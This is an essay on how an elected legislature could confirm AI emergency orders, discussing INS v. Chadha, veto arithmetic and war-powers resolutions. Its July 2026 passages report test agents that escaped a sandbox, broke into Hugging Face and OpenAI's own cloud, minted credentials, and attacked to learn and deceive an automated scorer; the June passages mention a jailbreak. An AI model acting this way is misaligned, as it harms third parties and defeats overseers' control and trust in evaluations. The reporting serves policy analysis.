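# Legislative confirmation of an AI emergency: votes, deadlines and the problem of speed

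## What a legislature would be asked to confirm, and how soon

Legislative confirmation of an emergency is a vote by an elected assembly, held within a fixed period, on whether the government may keep using special powers that it has begun to use on its own judgment. Many legal systems allow a president or cabinet wider powers in war, epidemic or natural disaster, because a small executive can decide faster than a large assembly. However, the official who decides that an emergency exists is usually the one who gains powers from the decision, and a confirming vote is a partial remedy for this weakness.

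In June 2026 the US government ordered restrictions on two AI models (the trained systems behind chatbots and automated agents) within a day of hearing that one of them might help attackers. The order needed no vote of Congress, and the company that made the models took both offline. In July, models that another company was testing broke into a third company's servers, and their developer took about a week to notice. The intrusion was over before Congress could have known of it.

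An emergency finding is an official determination that facts exist which unlock special legal powers. Confirmation is a vote by the legislature to keep the finding, and the powers that rest on it, in force. Under a disapproval rule, the emergency continues unless the legislature votes to end it. The choice between the two rules matters because legislatures often do nothing, which ends an emergency that needs confirmation but lets one subject only to disapproval continue. Under a confirmation rule, the executive may still act on its own finding during an interim period before a vote is due. Most of the difficulty in designing such a rule is deciding how long that period should be.

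### What the vote decides

A yes-or-no vote on "the emergency" combines three decisions that members might want to make separately. The first is whether something has happened, or threatens to happen, that is grave enough to count as an emergency in law. The second is which powers the government should get. A finding might allow it to shut a model down everywhere, to bar only certain people from using it, or merely to demand records from its developer. The third is whether those powers last for ten days, for six months, or until somebody revokes them.

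A member of Congress might accept that AI agents had broken into a company's servers and still think a nationwide shutdown order excessive. Another might accept the order for ten days but not for a year. If Congress votes only on the whole package, these members must either reject facts they believe or grant powers they do not want. The decisions also require different evidence. Members can judge powers and duration from the text of an order, but they depend on technical testimony for the facts, and that testimony tends to arrive last.

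The form of the vote also matters. The House and the Senate must both pass a joint resolution in the same words before it goes to the President. It has the force of law once the President signs it, and for most purposes it is the same as a bill. A concurrent resolution also passes both chambers, but it does not go to the President and generally lacks the force of law. Congress uses it for its own business and to state opinions.

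Presentment is the constitutional step of sending a measure to the President, who may sign it or veto it by returning it unsigned. Congress can override a veto only if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber support the measure. In an emergency, the finding under review is normally the President's own. The President can veto a resolution that would end the emergency, so opponents of the emergency need two-thirds in both chambers. The President wants to sign a resolution that confirms it, so presentment adds a little time but doesn't raise the number of votes needed.

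Senate rules let members prolong debate on most measures, a tactic called the filibuster. Closing debate takes sixty of the hundred senators, so a minority of forty-one can block a measure that a majority supports. That minority can keep an emergency in force if Congress must vote to end it, or delay the vote until the emergency expires if Congress must vote to continue it. Statutes that require such votes therefore often include a fast-track procedure, chamber rules that limit debate and secure a floor vote.

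### Who can declare an emergency now

US law has no general rule requiring Congress to confirm a declared emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the President alone decides whether a national emergency exists and names the statutes whose powers the declaration activates. The declaration takes effect without a vote, and Congress can only end it afterwards, by joint resolution.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor on 2 December 2026, but no vote followed. The speech changed no law, as Gioino (2026) explained in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, because only the President can make a formal declaration under the Act. As the Act stands, neither a senator nor a chamber can make the finding that unlocks the President's standby powers. Sanders wants Congress to pass the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which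 would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, and he plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. The new majority could pass a statute that restricts AI without calling it an emergency.

The declaration also doesn't reliably show when special powers are in use. The June order rested on export controls, which the Commerce Department administers at all times, with no need for a declared emergency. If Congress had required confirmation only for declarations under the National Emergencies Act, the requirement would not have covered that order, the most drastic federal intervention of the summer.

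### June: an order that lasted 18 days

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government several times that the release was coming and had heard no objection.

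On the evening of Thursday, 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers. They had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that bypasses a model's safeguards, and had used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Axios' source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. to give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down.

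The formal order arrived later that afternoon, at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost Fable 5. The order came less than a day after Amazon's call, and the shutdown followed less than five hours later.

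Withdrawing the order took longer. On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. On 30 June it lifted the controls altogether, ending the order after 18 days, and Anthropic restored general access on 1 July.

In those 18 days, Congress would have been confirming an order whose factual basis was in dispute from the first evening. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific account of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. In later tests, it found that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the firm Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic had shown her the report and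 had an evident interest in that conclusion. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of overconfidence and said that a prompt fix or a pause would have avoided the affair.

A second account, in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026), attributed the order to suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. Foreign access to the restricted model requires a different remedy from a jailbreak of the public one. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, the announcement in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the export-control term for goods reaching users whom the law excludes. That wording fits the China account better, though officials may have used their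 statute's standard language. Members who had to vote on Monday, 15 June, would have had two competing accounts and no public government document to help them choose between them.

### July: an intrusion that ended before anyone knew its source

The July incident began at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, during a run of ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had deliberately removed the agents' usual restrictions on hacking. The test environment was supposed to have no direct internet access, but the agents found a previously unknown flaw in supporting software, used it to get online, and attacked Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

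Accounts of when the attack began differ by a day. OpenAI's technical report, as summarized in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), dates the main part of the attack from 8 July and its peak from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. An earlier timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) begins on 9 July, as does the Reuters reporting carried in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. All three accounts date the end of the intrusion to 13 July.

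OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff that agents were using an improvised message board to move through the company's network, and the staff on call decided to let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that an internal team had seen the message board and some unauthorized internet access a month earlier.

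Hugging Face detected the intruder with its own monitoring, closed the flaw and rebuilt the affected machines. On 16 July it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an attack by an autonomous AI agent system and mentioned a report to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not yet know which model had driven the attack, and neither did OpenAI when it got in touch on 17 July as a worried customer. An internal alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI's staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found evidence that the agents were their own. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. It had already briefed the Trump administration, according to an unnamed source in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026).

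The federal government therefore learned of the incident in two stages. Law enforcement had heard of an attack by 16 July, though the exact date is unclear. The White House knew whose system was responsible by 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended. On 23 July an official said that Michael Kratsios, the President's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). The same day two House members proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal officials order a dangerous model shut down. On 31 July the chairman and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). That was 18 days after the intrusion ended, which happens to be how long the June order lasted.

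| Stage | June export controls | July intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 June: Anthropic releases the models | 8 or 9 July: the attack begins; 11 July: agents enter Hugging Face |
| Detection | By 11 June: Amazon's researchers find the jailbreak | About 13 July: Hugging Face detects the intruder; 20 July: OpenAI identifies its own agents |
| Government knows | Evening of 11 June | By 16 July of the attack; by 21 July of its source |
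| First effective action | 12 June, 5:21 p.m.: the order reaches Anthropic | About 13 July: Hugging Face removes the intruder |
| End | 30 June: the government lifts the controls | 13 July at Hugging Face; no earlier than 19 July inside OpenAI |

The last entry needs explaining because the hazard continued after the harm to Hugging Face had stopped, which the common description of a weekend attack that was over by Monday leaves out. According to Axios' account of the technical report, agents in OpenAI's test environment exploited another flaw on 19 July, the day of the alert, and eventually gained administrator-level access to part of the company's own cloud infrastructure. In a separate test run that day, another model created a new administrator credential for itself, using signing keys that earlier agents had left behind.

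The public account of the intrusion kept changing for weeks afterwards. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described models so fixed on the test that they broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions. On 28 July the company added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services. On 26 August, 44 days after the intrusion ended, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. It concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. This matters for deciding how dangerous such systems are, because an agent that plans how to cover up its cheating is quite different from one that steals answers.

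### Two speed problems

The July incident shows the first problem, which is that the harm may be over before a vote. Even if the chambers' rules had let Congress vote within an hour of Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, the attack would already have been over, the attacker would have been unknown, and nobody could have named an AI system in an order. Nearly all the lost time lay between the event and its discovery, a delay that faster reporting might shorten but that voting rules do not affect. In September, however, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's new framework for advanced AI included no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by models they had not yet released, such as the research prototype that led the July attack.

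Hugging Face contained the intrusion without any government order, so a vote would have added nothing to that effort. That is less clear for the following week, when agents were still breaking through barriers inside OpenAI, or for the industry as a whole. Both Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real-world systems during testing.

The second problem is that the government's measure may end before a vote, as could have happened in June. If a statute had given the executive an interim period of 30 days from the order of 12 June, the vote would have been due on 12 July, 12 days after the government withdrew the controls, and Congress would have had nothing left to confirm. A seven-day period would have forced a vote on 19 June, in the middle of the testing that eventually resolved the matter. During those weeks Anthropic trained a new filter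 that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and government evaluators tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong. A 14-day period would have ended on 26 June, the day of the first partial approval, and was perhaps the best of the three, but no legislator could have known that on 12 June.

This order's effects outlasted it, even though it was the kind of short order that critics of emergency powers usually ask for. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", since other companies would now avoid crossing the White House. When the controls ended, Anthropic announced that it would give government partners expanded early access to its most capable models. The company presented this as an extension of existing cooperation, and it may have been. Still, a rule that requires a vote only on orders in force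 would let the executive obtain lasting changes in behavior without a vote, through an order lasting two or three weeks.

An executive can avoid legislative review by not issuing an order, because a confirmation procedure covers only measures that have a legal form. The government first tried to persuade Anthropic, then gave it a deadline by telephone. Had the company given in by 2:30 that afternoon, the government would have sent no letter and made no finding, and a legislature would have had nothing to vote on. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the White House told OpenAI in the same period to pause the release of more powerful models.

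### Hours, days, weeks, months

A vote can help only while a yes or a no can still change the outcome. The length of that period varies enormously among AI emergencies, and it helps to sort them roughly by the unit of time involved.

Some emergency decisions are useful only if made within hours. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes how the agents that attacked Hugging Face gained administrator control across several of the firm's clusters in under 13 hours. During such an attack, an engineer, or at most an official who already has the authority, will have to cut connections and revoke passwords. Hugging Face has since set up its alerts to reach a responder within minutes. A legislature cannot take part in decisions this fast. It can only grant the authority beforehand or judge its use later.

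Other decisions leave a legislature a few days to act. After 13 July, the useful question was whether tests like OpenAI's should stop until somebody knew what had happened. An order stopping them in the middle of that week might have prevented the further break-ins of 19 July. Because nobody yet knew which developer was responsible, the order would have had to cover every large one, making it broad and weakly supported by evidence. A legislature that was already sitting, with its procedure fixed in advance, could conceivably vote on such an order within days, but one that had gone home for the weekend would probably be too late.

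A decision on the June controls would have remained useful for weeks. Once Anthropic had shut the models off, the immediate danger, whatever its true size, was contained, and the question became whether to keep them off. Each day of delay harmed users, since Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to a very large public and some customers were using such models for defense. But two weeks were enough to reproduce the jailbreak, compare other models and test a repair. A confirming vote is most promising in cases like this, where the executive has already dealt with the first danger, members can hear evidence from both sides, and their answer still affects what happens next.

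Other decisions can wait for months, such as what security a developer must have before it tests hacking agents, or whether to pause the most advanced systems as Sanders proposes. The full facts of what happened in July did not emerge until late August, and a rule written before then would have rested on a mistaken account of why the agents attacked. Ordinary legislation suits these decisions, and an emergency finding would mainly add pressure.

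A single incident can require decisions on several timescales. The July incident called for a decision within hours about Hugging Face's servers, within days about OpenAI's other tests, and over months about testing in general. So a statute should probably tie each deadline to the power being used, rather than set one deadline for "an AI emergency".

The slowest class may speed up, because AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. If they come to do most of it, capabilities that now take a year to develop could arrive much sooner. People who follow the field closely disagree about how near this is. Congress has time to write rules in the ordinary way if it is far off, but if it is close, a bill that sits in committee for months, as Sanders's has, could be out of date by the time it gets out.

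## Which kinds of vote the US Constitution allows after INS v. Chadha

For about fifty years, Congress used the legislative veto to check the powers it delegated. This was a clause in a statute that let one or both chambers cancel an official's action by their own vote, without sending the decision to the President to sign or veto. Nearly 200 statutes contained one by 1983, when the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a legislative veto in immigration law in *INS v. Chadha*. The Court's reasoning applies to almost all the others. A law that has Congress vote on an AI emergency therefore needs a form of vote that the ruling allows, and the choice of form largely determines how many members it takes to end an emergency.

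### One student and a vote without debate

Jagdish Rai Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport, came to the United States in 1966 on a student visa that expired in 1972. Immigration law let the Attorney General suspend the deportation of a person of good character who had lived in the country for seven years and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. In June 1974 an immigration judge found that Chadha met these conditions and suspended his deportation.

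The Attorney General had to report every suspension of deportation to Congress, and either chamber could cancel it by resolution before the end of the following session. Congress did not act on Chadha's suspension for a year and a half. On 12 December 1975, a week before the deadline, Representative Joshua Eilberg introduced a resolution to cancel the suspensions of Chadha and five others, whom his committee had picked from 340 cases. The House passed it four days later without debate or a recorded vote, and other members had no printed text. The Senate did not vote on it, and it did not go to the President. In November 1976 the immigration judge ordered Chadha deported.

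A year earlier, Eilberg had put a similar resolution to the House. When a colleague asked whether it merely confirmed what the Attorney General intended, Eilberg largely agreed, although it overruled the Attorney General. Congress met its deadline in both cases, but the members who voted had little idea what they were deciding. A short deadline for an AI emergency could easily lead members to vote with just as little understanding.

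### The majority's argument

Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for six of the nine justices. His argument has five steps.

1. Article I of the Constitution gives all federal legislative power to a Congress of two chambers and requires presentment of every bill. Another clause extends presentment to every order, resolution or vote that needs the agreement of both chambers, except on adjournment. The framers added it because James Madison feared that Congress would escape the President's veto by calling a bill something else.
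2. Some votes of a chamber are not legislation. An act is legislative if it has the purpose and effect of altering the legal rights, duties and relations of people outside the legislative branch.
3. The House resolution did alter them. Without it Chadha would have stayed, and because of it the Attorney General had to deport him. Otherwise only a new law could have produced that result.
4. Where the framers wanted one chamber to act alone with binding force, they wrote an express exception. They made four, for impeachment by the House and for trials of impeachment, appointments and treaties in the Senate, and none of them covers deportation.
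5. The resolution therefore needed the approval of both chambers and presentment to the President.

Burger granted that the legislative veto was useful, but held that this did not make it constitutional. Once Congress had delegated the decision to the Attorney General, it had to abide by that delegation until it changed the law through the ordinary legislative process.

Chadha concerned a veto by one chamber, but a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass, fails the same test because it is not presented to the President. Justice Lewis Powell, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, warned that the reasoning would apparently invalidate every legislative veto. Two weeks later the Court affirmed, without an opinion, a lower court's ruling against a two-chamber veto over Federal Trade Commission rules.

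Powell would have decided the case on a narrower ground, which is relevant to AI orders aimed at one company. He thought the House had acted as a court by applying a legal standard to six named people without a hearing, a lawyer or an impartial judge. The order of June 2026 concerned two models made by one developer, so a vote on it would also have resembled a trial. Presentment would not entirely solve this problem, since the Constitution separately forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish named persons without a trial. A temporary safety restriction is probably not a punishment. Still, a resolution would be easier to defend if it confirmed a finding about a class of systems and left officials and courts to apply it to individual firms.

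The Court struck down only the veto clause and left in place the Attorney General's power to suspend deportations. Justice William Rehnquist objected that Congress had always refused to grant that power without keeping some control over it. If a new statute gave the executive emergency powers over AI but let Congress veto them by concurrent resolution, a court might strike down the veto and leave the executive with the powers and no check on them. The drafters could guard against this by providing that the powers end if a court strikes down the veto.

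### What the dissent would have allowed

Justice Byron White thought the ruling forced Congress to either write impossibly detailed laws or hand broad powers to officials and lose control of them. He pointed out that agencies make binding rules every day without a vote of either chamber. The Court had also let farmers vote on whether marketing restrictions should apply to them, and he found it odd that Congress could give farmers a veto but not keep one for itself.

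White's main argument was that the law could still change only if the executive and both chambers agreed, as with a bill. Chadha was already deportable, and he could become a permanent resident only if the Attorney General suspended his deportation and neither chamber vetoed the suspension. The same reasoning would favor confirming an emergency by concurrent resolution, because the President would have consented by making the finding and each chamber would consent by voting for the resolution. But White was in dissent, and even he thought a two-chamber veto was harder to justify than a one-chamber veto.

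White's history of the immigration law also describes an early trial of confirmation. In the late 1940s Congress required both chambers to approve each cancellation of a deportation by concurrent resolution. The House Judiciary Committee soon reported that the rule was "not workable" and would interfere with the House's other business. In 1952 Congress went back to disapproval for some classes of cases. The problem was the number of cases. AI emergencies should be much rarer than deportations, but only if the statute reserves its special powers for serious events. If officials used them for every jailbreak, Congress would again face more votes than it could properly consider.

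### The National Emergencies Act after Chadha

White attached a list of the statutes that the ruling endangered, including the National Emergencies Act. As passed in 1976, the Act let Congress use a concurrent resolution to end an emergency the President had declared. This required only simple majorities in both chambers. In 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which satisfies *Chadha* because it goes to the President. The amendment fixed the Act's legal defect but created a serious obstacle, because the President could now veto the resolution.

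The emergency at the southern border showed the effect. President Trump declared it in February 2019 to spend more on a border wall than Congress had approved. The House voted 245-182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59-41, with twelve Republicans in favor. Trump vetoed the resolution on 15 March. The House tried to override the veto on 26 March, but the 248-181 vote was 38 short of two-thirds. Congress passed a second resolution that autumn, but Trump vetoed it too, and the Senate failed to override him.

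In 2023, a joint resolution under the Act became law for the first time, ending the COVID-19 emergency. The House passed it by 229-197 and the Senate by 68-23, and President Biden signed it on 10 April. The White House had already announced that the emergency would end on 11 May, so Congress brought the date forward by a month. Biden opposed the resolution but did not think it worth vetoing, although the House margin was too small to override a veto.

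### The arithmetic of ending and keeping an emergency

The House has 435 members and the Senate 100. If all of them vote, overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. When an emergency continues until Congress votes to end it, 34 senators or 146 representatives can therefore keep it in force by upholding the president's veto, even if everyone else in Congress wants it to end.

Under a confirmation rule the President needs 218 representatives and 51 senators, or 50 senators and the Vice President, who breaks ties.

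| Rule | Votes needed to keep the emergency | Votes needed to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproval, with a President who vetoes it | 146 representatives or 34 senators | 290 representatives and 67 senators |
| Confirmation, without a filibuster | 218 representatives and 51 senators | 218 representatives or 51 senators |
| Confirmation, with a filibuster | 218 representatives and 60 senators | 218 representatives or 41 senators |

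The figures assume that the Vice President breaks any tie in the President's favor and that both chambers actually hold the vote. The second assumption matters a good deal under a confirmation rule, because a Speaker who kept the resolution off the House floor could end an emergency that most members supported. The House therefore needs a fast-track procedure as much as the Senate does.

In 2019 the border emergency had the support of 41 senators, seven more than the 34 it needed under disapproval and ten fewer than the 51 it would have needed under confirmation. Some of the 59 who opposed it might have hesitated if their votes would have stopped the program, because a senator can vote against the President more freely when a veto is certain to follow. But the gap between 34 and 51 is wide enough that a change of rule would probably have changed the outcome.

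Confirmation also gives Congress something to bargain with. Suppose members would keep an order against an AI model for 30 days, but not for a year, and only if the developer may see the evidence. They can put these conditions in the confirming resolution. If the President vetoes it, the powers run out. Under a disapproval rule, the President can veto a resolution containing the same conditions and keep the powers.

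### Why a lapse clause passes and a concurrent resolution probably does not

A lapse clause ends a power on a set date unless Congress votes to continue it. Both chambers passed the statute containing the clause and presented it to the President, and the power ends under that statute without any further act of Congress. To continue the power, Congress passes a joint resolution, which also goes to the President. As with a legislative veto, the executive can lose a power because of what Congress does or fails to do, but a lapse clause does not let Congress alter anybody's rights by a vote that is not presented to the President.

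The Supreme Court said in a footnote to *Chadha* that limiting the duration of a power is well within Congress's authority. Another footnote quotes Madison, who expected at the Convention of 1787 that lawmakers would deal with the difficulty of repealing laws by passing laws that expire unless renewed.

Suppose instead that a statute let an AI shutdown order last 14 days and allowed Congress to extend it by concurrent resolution. From the fifteenth day, the two chambers' vote would be the only reason the developer had a legal duty to keep its model offline. That looks like a change in the duties of somebody outside the legislative branch, which requires presentment under *Chadha*. Supporters could call the vote a condition that Congress had attached to its own grant of power, much like the farmers' vote, but a developer with a great deal of money at stake would surely argue in court that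 presentment was required. The drafters would take this risk for almost no benefit, since the President is willing to sign.

A lapse clause ends only the powers to which Congress has attached it, so a clause in a new AI emergency statute would not by itself have affected the June export controls. Adding such clauses to existing laws requires a bill, which a President who values the powers can veto. Congress may find it easier to attach the clause when the executive asks for a new power.

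### The test of 2026

In 2026 Congress used a concurrent resolution against a President who was unwilling to comply, in a dispute over war with Iran. The War Powers Resolution is a 1973 statute meant to limit a President's use of force without the consent of Congress. Section 5(c) requires the President to remove forces from unauthorized hostilities if Congress so directs by concurrent resolution. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, and Congress had not authorized the use of force.

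*What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (Anderson, 2026) explains the procedural reasons why members of the two chambers pursued different kinds of resolution. After *Chadha*, the Senate created a fast-track procedure for joint resolutions to withdraw forces, while the House kept only its original procedure for concurrent resolutions. Opponents of the war could therefore force a vote on a binding measure in the Senate, but only on one whose legal force was doubtful in the House. Seven joint resolutions in the Senate and two concurrent resolutions in the House had failed before majorities began to form in May.

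On 3 June 2026 the House passed H.Con.Res. 86, a concurrent resolution by Representative Gregory Meeks of New York, by 215-208. The Senate adopted it by 50-48 on 23 June, with four Republicans voting for it and one Democrat against. It was the first resolution under section 5(c) to pass both chambers. According to Roll Call's *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran*, two Republican senators were absent, one in hospital and the other traveling with the President. If both had voted no, the resolution would have failed on a tie.

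A joint resolution with the same support would have gone to the President, who could have vetoed it. An override needs two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, and the resolution would have fallen 67 votes short in the House and 16 short in the Senate. Trump had vetoed an earlier measure to limit his power to wage war on Iran, as The Algemeiner's *Trump Vetoes ‘Very Insulting’ Iran War Powers Resolution* (2020) reported. No war powers resolution has overcome a veto, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

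#### Whether the resolution binds the President

Meeks told States Newsroom that the measure was binding and that the President had to cease all hostilities (*US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war*, 2026). The advocacy group Demand Progress made the fullest case for this view in a memo to reporters, *H.Con.Res.86 Is a Binding Directive Under the War Powers Resolution & Constitution*. The memo argues that in *Chadha*, Congress had given the Attorney General a power and then tried to take back one use of it. It argues that Congress had not given away the power to declare war, which the Constitution assigns to Congress. On this reading, section 5(c) enforces an existing limit on the President. The memo adds that no court has ruled on section 5(c), so reporters should not describe the resolution as merely symbolic.

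The administration takes the opposite view. A White House official quoted by BizPac Review (2026) said that the War Powers Resolution relied on a legislative veto of the kind the Court rejected in 1983. Executive lawyers have read the case this way from the start. The Nation quotes a Reagan administration memo that listed the resolution among the statutes affected. Justice White also listed section 5 among the laws in danger, and he wanted the case decided narrowly, partly to spare such laws. Anderson reports that most specialists think section 5(c) is probably unconstitutional.

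The case against binding force seems stronger, because the text of the presentment clause covers every resolution that needs both chambers, with no exception for war. The argument for binding force also faces a dilemma. Demand Progress writes that the resolution enforces existing limits on the President rather than creating them. If so, the President's duties were the same on 22 June as on 24 June, and the vote was evidence of what Congress wanted but created no new obligation. If the vote did create an obligation, it altered legal duties, and *Chadha* requires presentment. A court might still take a middle position, for example by treating the vote as proof that Congress had withheld its consent.

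Even a victory for Meeks would be of little use for AI emergencies, because his side's argument depends on the claim that Congress never gave the President the power in question. A statute on AI emergencies would grant the power at issue, so a dispute under it would be close to Chadha.

#### Legal effects without the force of law

Anderson, a former government lawyer, argues that a resolution can matter in court without being law. The executive defends its wars partly on the grounds that presidents have often used force without asking Congress and that Congress, by seldom objecting, has accepted the practice. A resolution passed by both chambers is plain evidence that Congress has not accepted it.

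The same evidence matters under the framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952, when the Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. A President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's expressed or implied will, which Jackson did not limit to statutes. Judges have also declined to hear disputes over war powers until the two branches reach a real impasse, and a formal vote of Congress helps to show one. Anderson thinks a concurrent resolution may persuade judges more than a vetoed joint resolution would, because Congress has adopted the concurrent resolution.

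How far this helps with AI depends on where the President's authority comes from. In June officials acted under export-control statutes, which put them in the position Jackson considered strongest, as long as they stayed within those statutes. A judge would have learned little from a hostile resolution about what the older laws allow. Such a resolution would count for more if a President closed data centers without statutory authority and claimed an inherent power to protect the nation, much as Truman did when he seized the steel mills.

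#### What followed the vote

The administration did not treat the resolution as an order. Officials maintained that hostilities had ended in early April. Negotiations with Iran were under way when the Senate voted, but the ceasefire deal then collapsed and the fighting resumed. By 17 July, *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (Finucane and Bridgeman, 2026) was describing the President as having defied Congress. The administration also claimed that the new fighting restarted the statute's separate 60-day limit on unauthorized hostilities.

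On 23 July the House passed another resolution by 214-208, as Jalonick (2026) reported in *Some House Republicans defect to again pass resolution*, while the Senate rejected a similar one. In mid-September the House passed a third by 220-204, with seven Republicans in favor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *House of Representatives passes Iran war powers resolution, limiting Donald Trump*. The June majority had depended on absences, and on 24 September the Senate rejected H.Con.Res. 89 in a 49-50 vote, although the House had already passed it.

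Enforcement required a lawsuit. On 23 July Rep. Gregory Meeks introduced a measure that would require the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to sue. Meeks's office said in *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks Drops Resolution Compelling Speaker Johnson* (2026) that a suit led by the Speaker would help with standing, the rule that only a party with a suitable injury of its own may bring a case. Johnson showed no interest, and said in September that he had nothing to do with the conduct of the war, Common Dreams reported in *'We Are in a Constitutional Crisis'*.

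*Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026) reports that NIAC Action, a private group that lobbies for Iranian Americans, sued without Congress in a federal court in Washington on the day of the September vote. The suit rests on the Constitution's clause on declaring war, so a judge could decide it without ruling on section 5(c). On 4 December, according to Common Dreams' *In 'Pioneering' Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault* (2026), the group and eight Iranians who had lost relatives in the war were asking a court to find it unconstitutional. No court had yet ruled, so the legal force of the vote in which both chambers told the President to stop was still uncertain more than five months later.

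The June export controls on Anthropic's models would have ended long before a judge decided whether a concurrent resolution against them was valid.

### Devices that remain open

Besides the lapse clause, Congress can use what the Court in *Chadha* called a report-and-wait provision. The executive must report a proposed action to Congress and wait a fixed period before it takes effect, which gives Congress time to pass a law blocking it. In 1973, for example, Congress passed a statute that stopped new rules of evidence for the federal courts from taking effect, and it later enacted a revised version.

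A waiting period defeats the purpose of an order that must take effect within hours, and a President who proposes an action can veto the law that would block it. A waiting period is better suited to later steps. A statute might let officials suspend a model at once for ten days, but require them to report and wait before making the restriction permanent. Congress and the developer would then see the evidence before the permanent restriction took effect.

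Congress can also forbid the executive to spend money on a particular purpose. The President can veto a freestanding ban, but needs Congress to pass bills renewing annual funding before it runs out. During Trump's first term, opponents of US involvement in the war in Yemen could not override a veto, but they got restrictions into later defense legislation. *Congress’s Options for Ending the Iran War* (Anderson, 2026) similarly advises the incoming Democratic majorities to wait for legislation that gives them some leverage, because they will lack the votes to defeat a filibuster or a veto on their own.

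Spending limits work best against expensive policies, and a war costs far more than an order to a software company. In June the government sent a letter, and Anthropic and its customers bore the cost. A spending ban could stop officials from enforcing such an order, but Congress would have to pass the ban while the order was still in force. A ban would be a more useful check on powers that need staff and equipment, such as seizing and running a data center.

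Congress can also still use concurrent resolutions for some purposes. The chambers control their own procedure, so they can use one to arrange a quick vote on a later bill. They might also use one to authorize a lawsuit in the name of Congress, which Anderson notes would be new. Neither use directly changes what a developer or an official must do.

### When the President finds no emergency

All these devices restrain a President who wants to use emergency powers, but they do not help when the President declines to use them. Congress cannot confirm a finding that the President has not made, and a lapse clause only ends powers that have been invoked. In an AI emergency, the President could well decline to act. The President might doubt the evidence, worry about losing ground to China, or be close to the company whose system caused the harm.

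In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the White House said it was monitoring the situation. Members of Congress who wanted an immediate halt to similar tests had no finding to vote on. They could have written their own restrictions into a joint resolution, but a President who opposed them could have vetoed it. Thirty-four senators would have been enough to sustain that veto, as they are when Congress votes to end a declared emergency.

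Congress might try to require the finding through a statute saying that the President "shall" declare an emergency when certain facts exist. Courts would be reluctant to enforce it. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on judicial review of agency action. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) it declined to review a decision that a statute had left to the President's discretion. Deciding whether a system "threatens" an emergency takes judgment, so a President who declared no emergency could usually defend that as an exercise of discretion.

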